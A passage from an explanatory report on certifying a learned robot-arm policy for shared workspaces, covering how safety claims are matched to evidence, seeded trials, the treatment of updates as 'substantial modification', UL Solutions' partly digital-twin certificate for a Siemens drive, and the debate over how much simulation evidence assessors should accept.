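| The arm stops before it reaches a person outside the contact area | Stopping times measured with the heaviest part | How often the stop will act |
| A dropped part cannot land on a hand | Tray, guard and drop tests | Where parts land |
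| The stop stays reliable | Circuit design, component data and regular checks | Nothing |
| The arm does its job | Real lifts | Most of the early evidence |

Seeded trials provide evidence for four of the five claims, but they are the main evidence only for the last. They are most useful for safety when they reveal evidence against the safety case. If one trial shows the arm swinging a part over the top of the guard, the third claim is wrong, even if the other 499 trials were perfect.

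Arranging the evidence this way also makes updates manageable. When the developer installs a new policy each month, the evidence for the stop still holds as long as the policy cannot override the stop and the speeds, loads and workspace stay within the assessed limits. The developer can rerun the seeded trials to check whether the new version still does its job and whether it moves in ways the safety case did not cover. European law treats an unplanned change as a "substantial modification" if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk so much that the machine needs certain new protections. An update that led the robot to throw parts into the tray would probably be a substantial modification.

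### A certificate based partly on a digital twin

Simulation has already contributed to formal certification. In January 2024, the American testing and certification company UL Solutions announced its first certificate based partly on a digital model of the product (UL Solutions, 2024). The product was the Siemens SINAMICS G220, a variable-speed drive, which electronically controls how fast a motor turns. After checking and validating a digital twin of the drive, UL Solutions used it for a temperature-rise test that the safety standard requires and combined the result with physical tests.

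That supports a narrower conclusion than "a regulator will accept a digital twin". Temperature rise is one quantity with a stated limit. It follows from well-understood electrical losses and cooling, and it usually changes gradually with small changes in load. A few thermometers on a real drive can show whether the twin is right. By contrast, a tiny difference in a slipping part's starting position can determine whether it lands in the tray or on the floor, and no short list of measurements would show that the twin predicts such cases correctly.

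The precedent applies more easily to some parts of the bench than to others. A twin could calculate the arm's stopping distance for every position, speed and load, and an engineer could measure the few longest on the real arm, which is close to what UL Solutions did. Certifying that the policy moves dangerously in fewer than one lift in 10,000 would be harder, because the twin's errors in simulating contact and people would limit the claim.

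### How much simulation evidence to accept

UL Solutions and Siemens want certifiers to use more simulation. They argue that it reduces the number of prototypes and reveals problems earlier, especially for products that come in many versions. The argument is strong in the case of robots, since a factory may want the same skill on 20 slightly different benches. But both companies have an interest in the outcome, because UL Solutions sells the service and Siemens promotes its own digital twins. The validation process is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how closely the twin had to match the real drive.

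Koetsier (2026) argues in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that a polished demonstration shows what a robot can do in ideal conditions, but not how it handles the rare, confusing situations that decide whether it is safe. Erikk Cass of iMerit wants manufacturers to show that they learn from every unexpected failure in use, though iMerit supplies AI training data and would benefit from that. Koetsier's criticism applies more to staged videos than to 500 trials with random conditions, but it still applies to a simulation whose designer left out the children, pets and clutter that Cass worries about.

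Cass also argues, correctly, that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something has already gone wrong earlier in its decisions. This is a good reason to improve the policy, but not to give the last safeguard less weight, because approval for a shared workspace depends on what happens after the policy has gone wrong.

The two sides disagree less when they consider which claims the simulation supports. An assessor can reasonably accept a digital twin's result for a quantity, such as stopping distance or temperature, that someone has also measured on the real machine at its most demanding settings. The assessor should use simulation to find problems with rare contact failures or with how people behave around a fallen part, but ask for other evidence that people are protected, rather than accept simulated estimates of either.
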